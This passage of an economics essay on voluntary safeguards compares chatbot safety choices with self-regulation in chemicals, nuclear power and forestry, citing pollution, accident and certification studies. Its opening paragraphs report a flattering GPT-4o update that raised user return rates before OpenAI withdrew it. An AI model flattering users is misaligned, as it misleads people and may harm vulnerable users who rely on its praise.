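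Altman announced the same month that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax some limits. Customers could choose a friendlier personality, and adults would later be able to have erotic conversations. OpenAI's first statement on the April update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had already argued that a single default could not suit 500 million weekly users. Letting users choose reduces the demand lost to a safeguard, because those who dislike the new tone can change it, but the people most at risk may be among the first to do so.

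These events fit the idea that a safer chatbot loses some use and that managers then try to win it back. They don't show how much use OpenAI lost. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides flattery, rivals were improving, and nobody has published results from a test that changed only the flattery. A target for daily users also doesn't specify how to reach it, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that Turley asked anyone to bring the flattery back.

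OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told the newspaper that the company tracks whether people return because that shows they find ChatGPT useful. Returning often does show this, but in the April test the same measure rose because the product had become worse for some users. By November 2025 the company also faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, and expected legal costs, which A/B tests don't measure, had become a much larger part of the decision than in April.

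### When a short test misleads

An A/B test that lasts a week or two can exaggerate what a company loses by treating its users better. Google found this with advertisements on its search pages. People learn to ignore advertisements when they see many poor ones, and start to click again when they see fewer and better ones. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how they separated this slow learning from the immediate effect of showing fewer advertisements.

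The company showed one random group of users a changed page for about three months while another group kept the usual page. Both groups then saw the same page, so any difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had learned during those three months.

This method produces a result only at the end, so they added a second comparison. Each day they also showed the changed page to a fresh random set of browsers, which had seen the usual page on almost every other day. Both groups saw the same page that day, so the difference in their behaviour measured how far the long-term group's habits had shifted by then. The shift was fast at first and then levelled off.

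An invented example shows why the length of a test matters. Suppose a search page shows four advertisements and people click each one 2% of the time, which gives 8 clicks per 100 searches. Google removes one advertisement, and clicks immediately fall 25%, to 6. But the remaining three are better, so people become more willing to click them. The click rate on each rises toward 2.8%, closing half the remaining gap every month. After two weeks, clicks are still 16% below the original level, so a company that stopped the test then would keep the fourth advertisement. Clicks return to the original level after about two and a half months and eventually settle at 8.4, which is 5% higher.

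Google's studies led it to cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues report was good for both users and the business. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) are a little more cautious about other websites in *Focus on the Long-Term*, where they expect that showing fewer advertisements could be neutral or even positive for business in the long run.

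The music service Pandora found that listeners also react slowly. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) divided almost 35 million listeners into nine groups that heard different numbers of advertisements for 21 months. The group that heard the most advertisements heard more than twice as many as the group that heard the fewest. Over the full period, extra advertisements reduced listening about three times as much as a month-long test would have suggested. Facebook has kept a small random group of users free of advertisements since 2013, but Collis and his co-authors found no clear difference between how much those users and others valued the service.

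Most people only put up with advertisements, so a company that removes some of them can expect its users to be grateful eventually, but many safeguards take away something users like. The Google result should carry over best to safeguards whose benefits users come to notice, such as a feed with less clickbait or a chatbot whose praise means something because it is rarer. Zuckerberg was betting on a similar effect when he cut viral videos.

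For other safeguards, a short test can underestimate the loss of demand. Students may not notice a watermark in their essays during the first two weeks, and demand begins to fall when a teacher catches one of them and the others hear about it. People who get more refusals may take months to try a rival product and switch to it.

OpenAI's test of a flattering version of GPT-4o showed a short-run gain that proved misleading. Test users each saw the model privately, and many liked it. Once everyone had it, people compared its answers in public and mocked it, a reaction that no test on a small group could have predicted well. OpenAI withdrew the model within days, so nobody learned whether the increase in people returning daily would have lasted.

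An A/B test can measure within weeks, to a fraction of a percent, how much a safety tool reduces use. Even a perfect test does not measure how the tool affects profit through lawsuits, new laws and reputation, because those effects may take years to appear and depend on what other companies do. Managers who compare a precise estimate of the loss with a vague estimate of the benefit may give the loss too much weight.

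### What leaks and lawsuits leave out

Outsiders know about TikTok's prompt because of an error. Kentucky was one of 14 states that had investigated the company for two years and subpoenaed its internal messages and studies. The state blacked out dozens of pages of its lawsuit, but reporters at Kentucky Public Radio and NPR could still read them. Allyn (2024) called this "a huge mistake". Reporters learned of the "bad for the world" test from an internal post that someone showed them, and much of the GPT-4o story came from employees who feared for their jobs.

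Leaked documents and those obtained by prosecutors over-represent safeguards that companies rejected or weakened. Employees have more reason to leak a decision that angers them than one they support. Prosecutors ask for documents after harm has occurred, so they may never ask about a safeguard that prevented it. Companies may also keep quiet about safeguards they adopt. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) notes that platforms are reluctant even to test removing harmful posts, because they fear accusations of political bias or censorship.

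If shelved safeguards are more likely to become public than adopted ones, outsiders could greatly overestimate how often companies shelve them. Suppose a company tests 1,000 safeguards, adopts 600 and shelves 400. If 10% of the shelved ones and 1% of the adopted ones become public, outsiders will know of 40 shelved safeguards and 6 adopted ones. The company will seem to have shelved 87% of its safeguards, when it shelved 40%. Leaks and lawsuits can therefore establish that a company once weakened a safeguard to keep people using its product, but not how often companies do so.

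Companies' own publications tend to describe safeguards that users don't mind. For example, OpenAI tested a safeguard that gives ChatGPT a short summary of earlier warning signs, so that it can recognise when someone may be planning to harm themselves or others. OpenAI reported that in ordinary conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries. This is useful evidence that some safeguards have almost no effect on how much users like the product, but a company has less reason to publish a test in which users clearly preferred the less safe version.

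Partnerships with academics avoid some of these problems, because the researchers usually commit to publishing before they know the result. In 2020 Facebook and a group of academics tested a feed without reshared posts. Users saw much less content from untrustworthy sources, but also clicked and reacted less, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. Kalra worked with an Indian video platform that agreed to publication because she gave it a pseudonym. The platform replaced personalised recommendations with random posts for 2 million users. They saw 27% fewer toxic posts but spent 35% less time on the platform. Most of that drop probably came from the duller feed, so the result is weak evidence of how much a filter for toxic posts alone would reduce use.

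Companies could answer many of these questions from data they already have. Collis describes how platforms keep a group of users out of every experiment for years to measure the combined effect of all their changes. A similar group that never received a particular safeguard would show how much that safeguard reduced demand in the long run, but the company would have to leave those users unprotected.

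## Pollution data on the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In the two-firm game, neither firm would adopt a safeguard alone. A trade association could in principle solve this by asking all its members to act at once. Researchers have checked whether companies in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme, polluted less than companies outside it. They used data from the Environmental Protection Agency, to which US plants that handle large amounts of listed toxic chemicals have had to report their releases every year since 1987. Outsiders can therefore see how much a plant pollutes without relying on leaks or lawsuits.

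### A programme to restore trust

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and the unfavourable share rose from 40% to 58%. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so careful companies shared the blame for careless ones.

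King and Lenox describe this shared reputation as a commons, like a fishery that any boat can deplete. It invites free riding, where a company benefits from others' restraint without sharing the cost. Suppose a $10 million clean-up would improve the industry's reputation enough to earn chemical companies a total of $30 million, divided in proportion to their sales. A company with 1% of sales would gain only $300,000, so it would rather wait for others to clean up. A company with 40% would gain $12 million, so it could pay for the whole clean-up and still profit. King and Lenox think that very large companies such as Du Pont had this kind of reason to support a common programme even if smaller ones did little.

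The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The association's roughly 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output, had to follow six codes containing more than 100 practices, on subjects from emergency planning to the safe transport of chemicals. The codes specified which procedures companies had to have, but not how much pollution they had to cut. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

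Each company assessed its own progress in a yearly report signed by its chief executive, and no outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled nobody in the programme's first decade, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied mainly on embarrassment, since the chief executive of a company that lagged behind would have to face the others at meetings. It also ran workshops for companies to learn from each other.

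### Dirtier members and slower progress

A programme that expels nobody may attract the companies it most needs to reform, a problem known as adverse selection. Membership can work like insurance, because after an accident a member can say that it followed the industry's accepted practice. Suppose this protection is worth $1 million a year to a dirty company and $200,000 to a clean one, and membership costs $500,000. Only dirty companies would join. Membership would then indicate a dirty company, but most people can't see companies' emissions and may take it as a good sign.

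King and Lenox tested this on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms, with data from 1987 to 1996. Some chemicals do far more harm per pound than others, so they weighted each release by its toxicity:

E = Σ (e / q)

King and Lenox divided the pounds of each chemical a plant released in a year by the size of spill that triggers an emergency report for that chemical, then added up the results. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so 10 pounds of arsenic count as much as 50,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then predicted each plant's total from its size and its branch of the industry. They classed a plant as dirty for its type if its total was higher than predicted.

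Companies with dirtier plants or in dirtier branches of the industry were more likely to be members. Members also tended to be larger, more focused on chemicals and better known, and such companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. King and Lenox measured how well known a company was by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands.

The evidence that dirty companies joined the programme for cover is weaker than it first appears. The association made Responsible Care compulsory for its existing members, so a company that disliked the codes could avoid them only by leaving and losing the association's lobbying and other services. King and Lenox found little sign that companies joining or leaving after 1990 differed from the other members. Dirty companies were overrepresented from the start, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the codes.

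Members then reduced their emissions, relative to similar plants, more slowly than non-members did. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left. That test is stricter but rests on little data, because few companies changed status. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about concluding that the programme slowed members' reductions, but more confident that it did not speed them up.

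The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members kept improving at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted the attention of campaigners and others to companies outside it. If so, Responsible Care reduced pollution mostly at companies that had not joined. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully in 1990, making them look dirtier than they were.

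### Correcting for who joins

Comparing members with non-members can understate or overstate the programme's effect. If companies joined because they were struggling to cut pollution and wanted advice, they would have improved slowly anyway. If they joined because they had already planned a clean-up, the programme would get credit for it.

*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study, estimates the effect of membership itself on a plant's pollution, using the fact that a company joins with all its plants at once. For example, if local officials press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow must do some of the work involved in Responsible Care. Joining then takes less extra work, so Dow's plant in Louisiana becomes more likely to be in the programme too. But the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution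 in Louisiana. The estimate therefore relies only on the differences in membership that such outside factors explain.

The method fails if Dow learns something in New Jersey that makes its Louisiana plant cheaper to clean up. In this example, membership would look more effective than it was.

The draft covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants were larger than other plants and had started out dirtier. Between 1990 and 2000, their average toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year, compared with 2.6% a year at other plants. Although this seems to favour the programme, members polluted roughly 20% more per employee than non-members with similar past pollution, size and surroundings. Correcting for who joins reduced this gap to between 3% and 5%, which was too small to distinguish from zero, so most of the gap seems to have come from the kind of company that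 joined.

The draft's 95% confidence interval for the effect of membership ran from a 2% cut in pollution per employee to a 12% increase. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised pollution per employee by 7 to 9%. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also criticised the data in King and Lenox's earlier study, which came partly from plants' own reports of how their output changed from year to year. A plant whose output fell by 20% might report the ratio of its new output to its old as 0.8, 8 or 80.

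The version published in 2013 used a larger sample of 3,278 plants over the same years and gave a much worse result. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so joining would have cancelled more than three years of that decline. Pollution per unit of activity rose by a similar amount, 15.1%, so higher production doesn't fully explain the increase.

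The study's estimate changed from no clear effect in one version to a 15.9% increase in pollution in another. It probably depends heavily on the sample and the method, so the exact figure should be treated with caution. But neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average. In the draft, the programme clearly reduced pollution per employee at only about 1% of members' plants.

Membership could plausibly make pollution worse if it relieves pressure on a company. Neighbours and campaigners who trust the programme may stop asking questions, and the company can then put off buying an expensive new filter. The draft found that cleaner plants were more likely to let their pollution rise after joining, perhaps because their good records gave them room to relax.

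### Fewer accidents, and a better reputation

The results for accidents are more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, applied a similar correction to 2,963 plants over the same period. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate was 0.66. Even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

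A company may have more reason to follow a voluntary code on accidents than one on pollution. An explosion can destroy the company's equipment and stop production for months, while other people bear much of the harm from routine emissions. The company therefore has reason to use other members' advice on preventing explosions even if nobody checks whether it does.

Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after Bhopal, and that this spillover shrank once the programme existed. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, that the programme raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern.

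In the profit test, members gained some R, the extra profit from people who value a safeguard, without polluting less than they otherwise would have. King and Lenox had anticipated this. A fishing association has to protect the fish because its members need fish to sell, but a chemical association whose problem is a bad reputation can try to improve public opinion without reducing pollution.

### What outside auditors changed

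Government rules covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), so much of the programme was no longer voluntary. The programme had at best delayed regulation that the industry may have hoped to pre-empt. By 2002, some companies had also begun to distance themselves from it.

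That year the association announced that outside auditors would check every member. King writes that the industry at first resisted the findings he and Lenox published, but then changed the programme's leadership and designed a way to discipline companies that broke the rules. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits, which covered their headquarters and a sample of their plants. They had to renew the certificate every three years.

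The auditors check a company's management system, meaning its procedures for setting environmental goals, measuring progress and correcting failures. They don't set a limit on emissions, so a company with high emissions can pass if it has a proper process for dealing with them.

To isolate the effect of certification, Vidovic and her co-authors compared how members' and non-members' emissions changed after 2005. Their 2013 draft found no difference between the two groups' percentage changes. A simple comparison in pounds seemed to favour certification, because the gap between the groups narrowed by about 58,000 pounds per plant. But members had started with higher emissions, so equal percentage cuts would also narrow the gap. For example, if one plant releases 200,000 pounds and another 100,000, and both cut their emissions by 30%, the gap narrows by 30,000 pounds.

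The published study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined the likelihood and severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect. Accidents are rare, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect.

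Certification may also have needed more time to work. The 2013 draft found signs that members were starting to outperform non-members in 2009 and 2010, although the recession could have affected the two groups differently. King thought the reforms seemed to be working, but the study he cited was published in 2005, too early to have measured the results of the audits.

The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, publishes more encouraging figures. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that since 2017 members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6%, greenhouse gas intensity by 14% and sulphur oxide intensity by 39%. Nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits. But intensity measures emissions relative to production, so a 14% cut in intensity combined with a 20% rise in output would leave total emissions about 3% higher. The council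 also gives no figures for non-members. Emissions have fallen across the industry for decades, so members could report steady progress even if the programme had no effect.

### A regulator behind the programme

Audits are more useful if companies that fail them face consequences. The US nuclear industry has had such a system since the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in March 1979. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), a panel appointed by President Carter recommended an industry safety body, which led to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams evaluate each plant and give it a confidential numerical grade. Slides from a presentation by James Ellis, a former head of INPO, list pressure from other companies and insurance rates among the ways it holds members to account.

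INPO can also bring in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has the power to close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to share its assessment of a member with the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in detail, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The two bodies still work closely together, and jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety.

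Even this arrangement could be slow. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania closed only when the NRC ordered it to shut down on 31 March 1987 because of operator misconduct, according to *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom*, by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. INPO's head called the plant an embarrassment to the industry, and a later INPO letter traces its troubles back to an evaluation in December 1984, more than two years before the shutdown.

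Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. That claim is harder to test than the claims for Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that almost every firm in a concentrated industry tends to join such a programme at the same time, which leaves few non-members for comparison.

The nuclear power industry was also easier to organise. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* counts only 26 companies, with reactors on 66 sites, and all of them need the government's permission to operate. Regulation also limited competition between them. A company that closed a reactor for repairs temporarily lost its output, but most of its customers could not switch to a rival.

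The Oil Spill Commission, which investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, considered a safety body for offshore drilling like the nuclear industry's INPO. Its *Changing Business as Usual* concluded that oil companies would not reduce the risk of accidents enough without effective government oversight. The commission's co-chairman said that any new industry body should supplement strong federal regulation.

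Inspections seem to make voluntary promises more reliable in other industries too. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that had committed to regulate themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. A company that makes a promise mainly to escape a threat may lose interest once the threat has passed.

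Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their promises. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a companion study by Toffel and Short, found that facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators then scrutinised them less. Both effects were clear only among facilities with clean records. Self-regulation therefore worked best where compliance was already good, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use it to reform the worst performers.

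### Why lost customers make a pledge harder to keep

A factory that buys a solvent gets the same solvent whether or not the supplier filters its emissions. Cutting emissions raises C, the cost of building and running a safeguard, but M, the profit lost because customers buy less, stays close to zero. A company in Responsible Care could pollute much less without giving its customers a reason to leave, unless it raised its prices.

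Two of the programme's codes came closer to being a safeguard that reduces demand. They asked members to check how their customers handled chemicals and to train those customers where necessary. A member that stopped supplying a careless customer would lose the sale, possibly to a company outside the programme. But the pollution studies measured releases from companies' own plants, so they don't show whether members ever turned a customer away.

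Members also have more to gain by cheating when a safeguard drives customers away. If filters cost $2 million a year to run, a member that quietly neglects them saves at most $2 million a year. In the two-firm game, a firm that dropped the safeguard while its rival kept it gained $22 million a year, because customers switched from the rival. An association would need a much larger penalty to prevent that, and Responsible Care did not use its penalties even when members had less to gain by cheating. Safeguards that lose sales should therefore be harder to sustain through self-regulation than cuts in pollution.

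Some of these safeguards would also be harder for outsiders to check than pollution. King and Lenox could study chemical companies because the law required each plant to report what it released, and they warned that similar research would be almost impossible in many industries. Outsiders have no comparable register of how much each chatbot flatters its users, so a company that had promised to reduce flattery could let it increase again with little risk of being caught.

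## Studies of forest certification

Forestry comes closer than chemicals to testing whether companies will give up sales, because a logging company that leaves trees standing beside a stream can't sell them. Two rival voluntary schemes in the United States set such limits. Environmental groups created one and the industry's trade association created the other, so researchers can compare rules that the industry's critics helped write with rules the industry wrote itself.

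### Two rival schemes

In 1992, governments at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro failed to agree on a binding treaty to protect forests. The World Wildlife Fund and other groups tried a market-based approach instead, founding the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Forest Certification Programs*. A company that wants the FSC label hires an independent auditor to check its forest against the FSC standard. Every firm that handles the wood on its way to the shop also needs a certificate, so that buyers can trace a labelled plank back to a certified forest.

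The American Forest & Paper Association launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) a year later. It had reasons to worry about public opinion. The industry's own polls had found that about 55% of people thought the industry did not practise sustainable forestry, Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice*. The US government had also listed the northern spotted owl as threatened in June 1990, which ended logging on about 9 million acres of the Pacific Northwest. The association made SFI compulsory for its members, but at first they could choose which criteria to measure and report on their own compliance. By 2011 SFI covered 58 million acres in the United States and FSC 33 million.

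### What it costs to leave trees standing

FSC certification can require a company to set aside 10% of a forest for conservation, according to Trellis' *How sustainable forest certification has failed*. Suppose a company sells 100,000 cubic metres of wood a year at $100 per cubic metre and spends $70 to produce each one. Its margin is $3 million a year, and leaving a tenth of the wood in the forest would reduce that by $300,000. The label would have to raise the price of the remaining wood by about 3.3% to make up the loss, and by more to cover the auditor's fee.

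A logging limit reduces how much wood a company can supply, but its customers still want the wood, so a higher price can make up for the lost volume. Watermarking a chatbot's text reduces demand instead, and a higher price is unlikely to make up for the students who leave because of the watermark.

The label's effect on price depends on the market. FSC reports that tropical timber with its label sells for 15 to 25% more at auction. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service found that companies had rarely gained the market advantage they expected. Moeltner and van Kooten (2003), in *Voluntary Environmental Action and Export Destinations*, also note the lack of evidence for a higher price. They suggest that many forests in rich countries already meet similar government rules, so certification may add little to a company's costs there.

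Unless certified wood sells for a higher price, the company in the example has a reason to join only if it would otherwise lose customers. If a retailer that buys 30% of its wood requires a certificate, refusing costs the company $900,000 a year and joining costs it $300,000.

### How Home Depot passed the pressure on

Environmental groups created that threat by campaigning against retailers. Activists picketed 150 Home Depot stores in 1998 and 1999 and sometimes chained themselves to piles of old-growth wood, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Good wood' labeling*. The Rainforest Action Network, which led the campaign, put the chain's share of the world's lumber market at close to 10%. Embarrassing one famous retailer was much easier than persuading millions of shoppers to ask where their wood came from.

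On 26 August 1999 Home Depot's chief executive, Arthur Blank, promised that by the end of 2002 the chain would stop selling wood from endangered areas and would give preference to certified wood. According to Grist, he said the company would absorb any added costs. A year later its rival Lowe's adopted a policy that named FSC as its preferred scheme, according to BuildingGreen's *Lowe's Releases Statement on Wood Purchasing Policies*. The two largest home-improvement chains in the world now favoured certified wood, so a supplier that refused certification had fewer alternative buyers.

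The pledge led Home Depot to buy more FSC products. According to a news report republished by IATP, an institute that works on farm and trade policy, the number of vendors supplying it with these products rose from five in 1999 to 40 in 2002. Its yearly purchases of them grew from $20 million to more than $200 million over roughly the same period. These purchases were still small compared with its wood sales of about $5 billion a year, which made up about 9% of its revenue.

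Home Depot's wood-buying commitment also left the company some discretion. BuildingGreen's *Home Depot Commits to Good Wood* called the commitment major but somewhat vague, and noted that the official statement did not require FSC certification. Slides that Forest Trends (1999) published two months later give the policy as "FSC or equivalent". The environmental group NRDC has since complained that the company never defined an endangered forest. In 2017 Home Depot adopted its strictest rule, which made FSC certification compulsory for wood from the Amazon and Congo basins, but AlbanyCEO's *The Home Depot Strengthens Forestry Protection and Improves Chemical Standards* (2017) reports that less than 1% of its wood products came from there. A large buyer can pass pressure on to its suppliers, but it also weighs its own costs.

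### Why American companies preferred their own scheme

When buyers asked for certified wood, American producers mostly joined SFI, while FSC spread widely in Europe. Sasser, Prakash and colleagues (2006), in *Direct Targeting as an NGO Political Strategy*, used data on individual firms to ask why direct pressure from campaigners had not pushed American companies into FSC. They concluded that the companies wanted to keep control over the rules they worked under, because their relations with environmental groups were hostile.

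A company that joins FSC accepts the current standard and gives others a say in the next one. Environmental groups, social groups and businesses have equal votes, and any of the three can block a proposal. In the profit test, the company therefore has to estimate a lost margin that may grow after it joins. In SFI's early years, by contrast, industry representatives wrote all the rules.

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) began to require companies to preserve at least 80% of the intact forest landscapes (large areas still in their natural state) inside their certified forests. Russian logging concessions that contained such landscapes then became less likely than other concessions to obtain or keep a certificate. The rule seems to have helped protect these landscapes in the forests that stayed certified, but a voluntary scheme that tightens its requirements can lose the members whose forests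 most need protection.

Foreign customers also affected whether companies sought certification. Moeltner and van Kooten analysed surveys of forest companies in Canada, the United States and Germany, and found that a company's location and export destinations played a key role. Whether the company cut timber on public or private land made no significant difference. In their account, a certificate saves an exporter some of the advertising and lobbying it would need to win over reluctant foreign buyers.

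### Competition between the two standards

Competition between two standards could weaken both, since companies can choose the more lenient one, or strengthen both if buyers can tell them apart. Home Depot at first accepted only FSC's certificates, although the trade association pressed it to recognise SFI. The chain then paid a consultant to compare the two. The consultant found that FSC put more emphasis on ecological protection and that SFI had more lenient checks. The Congressional Research Service writes that, largely in response, SFI began requiring outside audits and separated from the trade association.

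Builders added to the pressure through LEED, a programme that certifies green buildings in the United States and gave credit only for FSC wood. SFI kept revising its standard to qualify, but in 2010 LEED's members voted against accepting other schemes.

*Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott, 2020) compared the written rules of FSC and SFI on 48 issues between 2008 and 2016. It measured both the range of issues each standard covered and how prescriptive the standard was, meaning how often it set a mandatory requirement. The two schemes covered a similar range throughout. Both became more prescriptive, but FSC did so to a greater degree, and the gap between them widened. SFI often used language similar to FSC's but without the costly thresholds, as in these examples.

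| Issue | FSC in the United States | SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Converting forest to other uses | Bans it, with narrow exceptions | No specific policy |
| Old-growth forest | Normally maps it as conservation forest | Asks companies to support conservation programmes |
| Threatened species | Companies must survey for them or assume they are present | Companies must protect them at known sites |
| Public reporting and consultation | Compulsory on public and private land | Compulsory on public land |

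The requirements that FSC added were also more likely to cost companies money, while many of those that SFI added may even have benefited them. Competition therefore tightened the industry's scheme, but mostly where stricter rules cost companies little, as the profit test would predict. A trade association can add rules on training and planning without asking its members to give up much timber, and a retailer that only wants to see a certificate may not notice the difference.

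Judge-Lord and his co-authors compared only written requirements, so their analysis would make a strict rule with careless auditors look better than it is in practice. The rules have not become simpler since then, and FSC's *Forest Stewardship Standard for the Conterminous United States of America* (2026) is 250 pages long.

### Who joins when a programme can expel its members

A standard's effect also depends on which companies it attracts. Responsible Care attracted more polluting companies and went a decade without expelling any. To see whether this was true of other trade associations' programmes, Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four of them in 2003, using a sample of more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to Lenox's summary in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (2003), the more polluting firms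 tended to join at least one programme, and the cleaner firms tended to join another. Only the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules.

The threat of expulsion could keep dirty companies out of an association. In the invented example for Responsible Care, only dirty companies joined, and each gained $500,000 a year after paying for membership. If the association expelled any member that didn't clean up, and cleaning up cost a dirty company $800,000 a year, that company would lose $300,000 a year by joining, so it would stay out. Outsiders could then trust that members were clean, and clean companies would join if that trust made membership worth more to them than it cost.

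Nash describes how the National Association of Chemical Distributors disciplined its members. It suspended several companies that missed a 1992 deadline for assessing themselves. In 1995 it expelled three more for refusing to have their environmental policies checked, and it later expelled nine others that refused an on-site audit. The distributors were stricter than the chemical manufacturers partly because the manufacturers were their suppliers and had begun to audit them, each in its own way. A single tough audit saved the distributors trouble and kept their suppliers willing to deal with them.

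Four programmes are too few to prove that expulsion explains the difference between them, and Lenox presents this explanation as speculation. The industries also differed in other ways, and an association may find it easier to be strict if its members already pollute little. Pollution is also a poor measure of how well a company manages forests, because a company can run a clean paper mill and still cut too many trees.

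### What changed in the forests

Some of the best evidence that private pressure can protect forests comes from Chile. Heilmayr and Lambin (2016) studied three private schemes there, including FSC, that aimed to stop companies from replacing natural forest with timber plantations. They matched properties in each scheme with similar properties outside it and compared how deforestation changed in the two groups. The schemes reduced deforestation on participating properties by 2% to 23%. Schemes in which campaigners and companies worked together did better than the more confrontational ones.

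Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018) compared deforestation in individual Mexican forests before and after FSC certification and could not detect any effect. Blackman gave two possible reasons when discussing an earlier version of the study with Trellis. Small, badly run logging operations are common in the tropics and seldom seek certification, and much of the forest loss in developing countries comes from farming and ranching, which a logging standard doesn't cover. The effect of rules for companies in Chile is less surprising, because the companies under pressure there were converting the forests themselves.

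Deforestation is only one measure of certification's effects. A 2016 analysis that combined many studies found that FSC certification had reduced damage and improved working conditions within tropical forests.

The most detailed evidence on how companies respond to auditors comes from Doremus (2015), *Three Essays on the Effectiveness of Voluntary Forest Certification*, which used government records of all industrial logging in Cameroon from 2003 to 2009. Before certifying a forest, FSC's auditor records how the company currently logs and then sets limits relative to that baseline. The company therefore gains by making its baseline look worse. Doremus compared each forest before, during and after the auditor's baseline visit, and compared tree species that regrow poorly with those that are plentiful.

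In the baseline year, the average size of the trees that companies cut fell by 7% for species that regrow poorly, and by 21% for the species most at risk. Companies also cut 60% more trees in the forest under audit, and then went back to normal. Their total production that year did not change, so they seem to have moved logging there from their other forests. Heavy logging during the baseline year could persuade the auditor that limits would be expensive for the company, and that only mild ones were reasonable.

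After certification, the at-risk trees that companies felled were the same size as before the certification process began. But the auditor saw an improvement, because the trees felled during the audit were smaller. If the average trunk measured 100 centimetres across before the audit, 79 during it and 100 afterwards, the auditor would record an increase of 27%, although the trunks were no larger than before the audit. A developer that promised to cut its chatbot's flattery by a fifth from this year's level would have a similar reason to let flattery rise first. A fixed limit, such as a minimum trunk size for each species, would avoid the problem.

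Certified companies in Cameroon also felled 36% more trees in total, which Doremus thinks is because certified timber sells for a higher price. Certification there seems to have increased sales without making logging more sustainable, so this case can't show whether companies will accept a lasting loss.

Critics of FSC often blame auditors, because auditors are paid by the companies they inspect. FSC's director general replies that companies pay their financial auditors in the same way. Even honest auditors can measure only what the rules require, and Doremus thinks the trouble in Cameroon came from the design of the baseline rather than from auditors who would approve anything.

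An audit also covers only the forest that a company submits. David Gehl of the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, told Trellis that many companies seemed to certify one forest and use the label to improve the image of far larger operations elsewhere. In 2015 an undercover investigation linked Holzindustrie Schweighofer, a large Austrian company with FSC certification, to illegal logging in Romania. An expert panel advised FSC, which environmental groups had helped to found, to cut its ties with the company. FSC at first only suspended it. FSC cut ties after environmental groups protested, but was soon working on a plan for the company's return.

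### Whether AI has a Home Depot

Nash suggests that environmental codes may work best when large, well-known companies impose them on the businesses they trade with, because ending a contract is a simple and effective punishment. In 1999, for example, Ford and General Motors told their main suppliers to get their environmental management certified. An AI developer that depended on a few such buyers could face the same pressure.

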